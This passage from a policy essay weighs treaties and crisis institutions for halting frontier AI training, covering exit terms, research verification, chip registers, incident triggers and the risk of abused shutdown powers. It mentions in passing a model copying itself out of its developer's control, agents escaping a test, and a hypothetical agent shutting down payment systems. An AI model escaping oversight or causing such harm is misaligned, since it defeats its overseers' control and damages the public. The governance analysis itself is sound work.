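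Finke therefore recommends starting restrictions at once and settling the details later. The restrictions would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly catching up. The notice period is short because this could happen quickly, as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months.

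The two exit schemes favour different members. The draft treaty requires both the United States and China to agree before restrictions are lifted, so either can prolong the halt indefinitely. Finke's plan requires agreement to extend the halt, so a member that wants to race can wait for the fifth year. A country that is behind would probably prefer Finke's plan, while a leader that wants to preserve its position would probably prefer the draft treaty. In Gan's example, cooperation fails well before either halt would end, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper or members stop adding chips. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection over time or schedule an earlier restart.

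### Objections and replies

Research is the hardest part of a halt to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody knows a reliable way to find every cluster that small. But Scher argues that methods which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier must eventually use more chips. Probably at most tens of thousands of people can do this research, and many would stop if it became a crime.

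Scher lists 28 possible ways to check on research, including code reviews, interviews and undercover operations. Scher also guesses, admitting that this is speculative, that a ban could cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level. If progress were proportional to effort, researchers working at 10 per cent of the present level would take ten years to make what is now one year's progress. But AI systems may soon do much of this research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

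One critic of Plan A raised a version of the same problem, commenting that it does too little to stop researchers from publishing a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make limits on large data centres useless. Plan A's response is that it does try to slow such discoveries, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only Washington and Beijing knew an efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing.

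A government could also break the agreement by building a secret data centre. According to the draft treaty, such a centre would need chips from a handful of manufacturers, whose sales records inspectors could check, and staff who might inform on it. An American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, so money does persuade some people to speak. Rewards may not work as well in a military laboratory in a country where informing on the state means prison. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any site, but no member has ever asked for one, so they are a weaker safeguard than they sound.

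A halt would also deny people better medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this and add that the United States would lose its lead. They reply that people would keep today's models, that the treaty allows exceptions for safe uses, and that no government would tolerate a 10 per cent chance of extinction from any other technology. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put it lower. Even a much smaller risk could justify a short halt, but the case for giving up decades of benefits depends heavily on the estimate of the risk.

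Finally, the power to enforce a halt could itself be dangerous. Governments would know where all large chip clusters were, monitor researchers and decide which models people could train. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and that shared control between countries and narrow legal powers would limit abuse. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who does not will compare the treaty with ordinary AI companies and see a large increase in state power. Smaller countries also have reason to object, because Washington and Beijing could destroy another country's data centre and would at first be the only members of the council that reviewed the attack.

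## Which lessons of the crisis regimes apply to a halt

Every proposal for a halt depends on institutions that do not exist yet, including a body to receive reports, a trigger and a way of taking decisions. Oil importers, health ministries and nuclear regulators have had theirs for decades, but some of their practices depend on conditions that a halt lacks. Some work only because members gain by acting, while a developer that stops alone usually loses by it. Others work only because everyone agrees that there is a danger, and governments disagree about how dangerous the next model will be.

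### Arguments for and against borrowing

Mengesha finds three practices common to nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Members promise in advance to notify and consult one another, they follow compatible procedures, and they have a permanent place to meet. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry built around scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. The registry could start within one country or among allies.

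The evidence for this comes from the record of the older regimes and from climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed. Nobody has tried the registry. It would not require anyone to stop training, so the argument supports a better response to accidents more than a halt.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that binding rules on frontier AI will probably have to wait for a crisis, and compare three earlier crises. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond. Governments then required banks to hold more capital. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international regulation followed because no institution had jurisdiction.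 COVID-19 did far more harm, but disputes over its origin, distrust of experts and a weakened WHO obstructed a joint response.

They conclude that governments should prepare draft treaties, legal powers and technical means of shutting systems down before an AI crisis, though they think it would be better to agree on rules without needing a crisis. Three cases are too few to show which conditions mattered most. None of the three led governments to permanently stop an activity they wanted to continue. Banks, for example, had to hold more capital but went on lending.

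*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a government must be able to do, because nobody can predict which crisis will come. For example, influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not fit a coronavirus that spread through people without symptoms. The paper's method assesses 65 capabilities, such as containing a model or its computing power, across 28 scenarios. Raters judge whether each capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

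In a pilot with 13 of the capabilities, the team judged that a government could improvise only one. It rated as many as 12 indispensable for cases where a developer loses control of its AI. The team made these ratings itself, at most two for each capability, and treats them as illustrations. They suggest what a government may lack, but not whether rival governments would agree to limit themselves.

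In an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for thresholds and crisis channels but says rivals would not keep to a halt. He thinks a restraint lasts if each party benefits from observing it whatever the others do, and gives two examples. The first is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, since an army whose machines escalate on their own endangers itself first. The second is a direct line between the major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. In the payoff example, these are restraints whose benefit to the player, b, is greater than their cost, c.

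Amir's main evidence is that China kept developing advanced chips after the United States restricted sales. Within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. But this shows how a country reacts to a restriction imposed by its rival, not to a limit that both accept. The diplomacy of 2026 supports him better. Washington and Beijing made some progress on an incident channel and on human control of military decisions, but neither promised to slow any training. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September summit may already have come close to the most the two countries can agree on.

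But Amir's condition is less fixed than he suggests. Members of an agreement can change what each of them gains, as the ozone treaty did by limiting trade with outsiders. A developer that feared its own next model enough would also stop regardless of what its rivals did. And one of his examples may not meet the condition. He notes that AI shortens military decisions from hours to minutes, but an army that waits for human approval could then lose to one that does not.

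### Reports, triggers and data

Outbreak alerts separate reporting from acting, and this lesson applies to a halt. A state that reports an outbreak does not commit itself to closing anything. WHO's Director-General decides whether there is an emergency, and governments then choose their own measures. The separation works even when governments disagree about the danger, because a report can consist of facts. A government that thinks AI risks are exaggerated can still report that agents escaped from a test. The separation also works when members gain nothing from the action that may follow, since they have not promised to take it.

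However, a halt could weaken the separation. If a company had to suspend its own training as a direct result of its report, it would have a reason to stay silent, as governments do when they expect travel bans. If all developers had to stop, the reporting company would not fall further behind its rivals.

An international duty to report would also require national reporting laws. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that the United States and China would each have to require their major companies to report serious incidents before agreeing on when to notify each other. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

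Agreeing on the trigger beforehand saves time in every regime, but a trigger is easier to define for oil because lost barrels are simple to count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts the health regulations' list of diseases that states must always report. An incident would call for international coordination at once, without proof of harm, if an AI system had helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone had stolen a model's weights, or if a developer had lost control of its system. Other incidents would qualify if they were severe and spread across borders, and near misses could lead to a lower level of alert. By these criteria, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control.

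Such a list can trigger a meeting, but a halt in training needs evidence that the *next* model would be dangerous. Developers' published thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. False alarms would also be common. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and one new model in 20 is dangerous. Out of 100 models, it would flag on average 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two halts in three would be unnecessary.

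The lesson applies to a halt if negotiators change both the trigger and its consequences. The trigger could be an observable event or the amount of computing used in a training run, and the first consequence could be a consultation or a pause of a few weeks. Members would then lose little from a false alarm.

The oil, health and nuclear regimes each have a permanent organisation that collects information even when there is no crisis. Members find the IEA's market data useful at such times, and a government may want to measure a danger without being convinced that it exists. A permanent body could be even more useful for AI, because a joint halt depends on what the more sceptical side believes, and joint research could change that belief.

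The national AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), American agreements for early access to new models began with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and covered Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. But the institutes are small. Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. They also think China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. An international body might therefore begin with incidents, chips and tests of published models. The lesson still applies with that narrower scope, though data will not persuade a government that has other reasons to reject the conclusion.

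### Oil stocks and chip registers

Releasing oil stocks directly relieves a shortage, because each barrel released replaces a missing one. The nearest equivalent for a halt is a declared inventory of AI chips, which governments could use to decide where to inspect and what to switch off, but which would not stop training by itself. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), keeping the option of restraining AI would also require the draft treaty's other main measures, from a limit on computing to restrictions on research, and monitoring hardware that guards against tampering.

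A government could want a list of its own large data centres for energy planning and defence, even if it does not agree that AI is dangerous. It has less reason to give the list to a rival, because the list would show the rival what to attack.

A chip register must also be much more accurate than an oil register. If IEA members held 1 per cent less oil than they declared, it would hardly matter in a crisis. If a country had one million H100-type chips and left 1 per cent off its register, the missing 10,000, running at half their top speed, could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. The lesson therefore applies only with a change. Governments can count chips at home now and exchange the figures later, but inspectors would have to check those figures against sales and production records before a halt could rely on them.

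### Votes, penalties and compensation

Crisis regimes can act without everyone's agreement. WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency even if most of the emergency committee advises against it. Under the IEA's 1974 agreement, a 7 per cent oil shortage would trigger consumption cuts and oil sharing unless a special majority voted to stop them.

A country outvoted in a crisis regime can usually accept the result because it loses little or also benefits. If other countries voted to halt AI training, the United States would have to give up its lead and China its chance of catching up, and either could leave. A vote therefore could not start a halt, which needs the consent of every country able to train frontier models. Votes could settle narrower questions, such as whether inspectors may visit a site, if both leading countries had agreed to accept sometimes losing. The draft treaty does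 not require even this, because it lets either country block an inspection.

IEA members released most of the oil they had promised without threat of punishment, because high prices hurt them too. WHO cannot penalize governments either, and dozens ignored its advice on borders. Mengesha defends starting without enforcement, arguing that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later and that even partial coordination makes others' responses easier to predict. This argument is right for warnings, because each additional country that reports adds information. It does not apply to a halt if one developer that continues training is enough to cause the danger.

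Relying on recommendations therefore fails. One possible penalty is the bond Mengesha proposes, which a company would forfeit if it did not act as promised. In the example where continuing alone brings an extra advantage, a player gets 2 by breaking a joint halt and 1 by keeping it. A bond of more than 1 removes the temptation if a breach is certain to be detected. If only one breach in three is detected, the bond must exceed 3, the whole cost of halting. Rival governments would also have to find somebody they both trusted to hold the money.

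Compensation can work even when members would not otherwise gain by acting, but whoever pays must believe in the danger. It worked for meningitis reports and in the ozone fund, but a lead in AI is much harder to price. Mengesha suggests lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts as rewards for companies that file good plans. These might compensate companies for the planning, but hardly for giving up a model.

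Compensation is more likely to work with countries that have no frontier developers. Many of them depend on American or Chinese technology and care most about access to it, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A guarantee of access to existing models might persuade them to register their chips and refuse to host secret data centres. For the United States and China, the only adequate compensation would be for the other side to halt too. With these changes, the lesson about compensation applies to a halt.

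### Starting after a shock

Governments founded the IEA after the oil embargo, wrote the notification convention after Chernobyl and strengthened the health regulations after SARS. Each shock made the danger plain and showed them what they would gain from a common response. Preparation also helped. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. An American-led draft to limit them was ready years before the Montreal Protocol's members adopted limits in 2016.

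For AI, a shock may come only after someone has trained the dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues expect that controls on its use would have to be more invasive than controls on training. Governments could still use a shock to win approval for a halt if they had already drafted the agreement and built the monitoring.

| Lesson | Does it work only if members gain by acting? | Does it work only if the danger is agreed? | Verdict for a halt | Reason or change needed |
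|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting from acting | No, though punishment discourages reports | No | Holds | Sceptical governments can report facts without promising to stop |
| Agree the trigger beforehand | No, if the first step is cheap | Largely | Holds if changed | Use events or computing, and begin with a consultation or short pause |
| Keep a standing body that gathers data | No | No | Holds | Shared data may narrow the dispute |
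| Build the means of response early | Partly | No | Holds if changed | Inspectors must check chip registers, which stop nothing by themselves |
| Decide by vote | Yes | Largely | Fails | A country that loses the vote can leave and keep training |
| Rely on recommendations without penalties | Yes | Partly | Fails | A lone defector may gain a lasting lead |
| Compensate those who bear the cost | No, it creates the gain | The payers must agree | Holds if changed | Pay countries outside the race; the leaders need each other's restraint |
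| Found the regime after a shock | Largely | Yes | Holds if changed | Draft and build first, because the shock may come too late |

### Readiness before a decision

Most of the lessons that apply to a halt concern readiness, which governments could build before deciding whether to halt training. Drills, expert rosters and national contact points are useful for both alerts and halts, and hardly anyone objects to them. People disagree about inspectors, chip registers and legal powers to stop training, which may go unused or be misused.

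A mechanism for halting AI training could go unused, as the IEA's oil-sharing mechanism and the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections have. An unused capacity can also decay. Mengesha warns that companies may file plans they cannot carry out, and that monitoring without steady funding turns into occasional check-ins. American planners wrote 15 disaster scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them related to terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues say these still shaped the country's list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges that its design for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" depends on political will that may not appear.

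Disuse is a weak objection to emergency powers, since most emergency equipment sits idle and a power to inspect may deter cheating without being used. Misuse is a more serious one. A government that knew where every large cluster was and could order any of them to stop might use that power to punish a company that criticised it or to protect a favoured competitor. The June 2026 order against Anthropic may be a mild example, if the company was right that rival systems had the same vulnerability.

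The June order also supports the reply that governments will use such powers whether or not anyone has prepared them. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order that recognised the risks of frontier AI but did not say who could order a halt to its use, according to *The Law of Stop*. The government acted anyway, through export controls. A law on stopping AI could at least name the official responsible and the grounds for an order. Wilkinson and colleagues would limit emergency powers to conditions set beforehand and subject them to courts and public scrutiny. These safeguards are most useful where courts are independent, and no court could reliably enforce them between the United States and China.

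Supporters of readiness also argue that nobody could build it in time once it was needed. Chip tracking and inspection would take years to set up, and Mengesha and colleagues found little in their pilot that a government could improvise. They also found that institutional preparation and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for choosing priorities. But when they counted only measures that could decide the outcome of a crisis, institutional preparation qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. The misuse objection is therefore hard to avoid, because the harmless parts of readiness seldom decide the outcome and a government could abuse the parts that can stop a dangerous system.

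Suppose, using invented numbers, that readiness costs 5 and that being able to halt in time is worth 100 if a halt proves necessary. Readiness is then worthwhile if the chance of needing a halt is above 5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of misuse that does 40 worth of damage adds an expected loss of 4, which raises the threshold to 9 per cent. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon will want the whole system, while someone who doubts the danger and distrusts the government can reasonably refuse it.

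The case for preparing in advance is strongest for measures that limit a government as well as equip it, such as a law on who may order a stop, and for technical work that takes a long time, such as secure monitoring hardware. It is weaker for broad shutdown powers, which a parliament could draft now and bring into force later, with an expiry date. No safeguard changes the fact that monitoring prepared for a halt lets governments stop training without giving them a reason to do so.

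### After a severe accident

Suppose an AI agent under test at a large company shut down payment systems in the United States, China and Europe for several days, and investigators from all three agreed on the cause. Such an accident would meet the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues think are most likely to produce lasting rules, because the cause would be clear, all the major powers would suffer, and central banks already know how to work together. Governments would probably agree on a duty to report AI accidents within months, as they did after Chernobyl.

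The accident would also make a halt more attractive. In the payoff example, a joint halt is stable if both sides value averting the danger at more than 5, which is the cost of halting plus the advantage of continuing alone. If the accident raised the more sceptical side's estimate from 4 to 7, a joint halt would become stable. But the accident would also show what such an agent could do to an enemy. If that raised the advantage of continuing alone from 2 to 5, the threshold would rise to 8 and a joint halt would be unstable again.

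Other differences from the crisis regimes would remain. The danger would come from work that members profit from, and a halt would have to last long after the payment systems had recovered. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a crisis creates an opportunity that closes as attention moves on. Inspectors would need new technology to see what was running on a chip. Members would also have to worry about a secret project, perhaps more than before.

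Governments might also blame the company responsible and let better-run ones continue. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did little harm outside the plant. It led other countries to review their operator training and emergency plans, but not to sign a treaty. The Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet the international response was a non-binding action plan. Neither accident led countries to agree to close their reactors.

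Even an undisputed accident would be evidence about a model that a company had already trained. The company could admit everything that went wrong and still argue, perhaps correctly, that its next model would have better safeguards.
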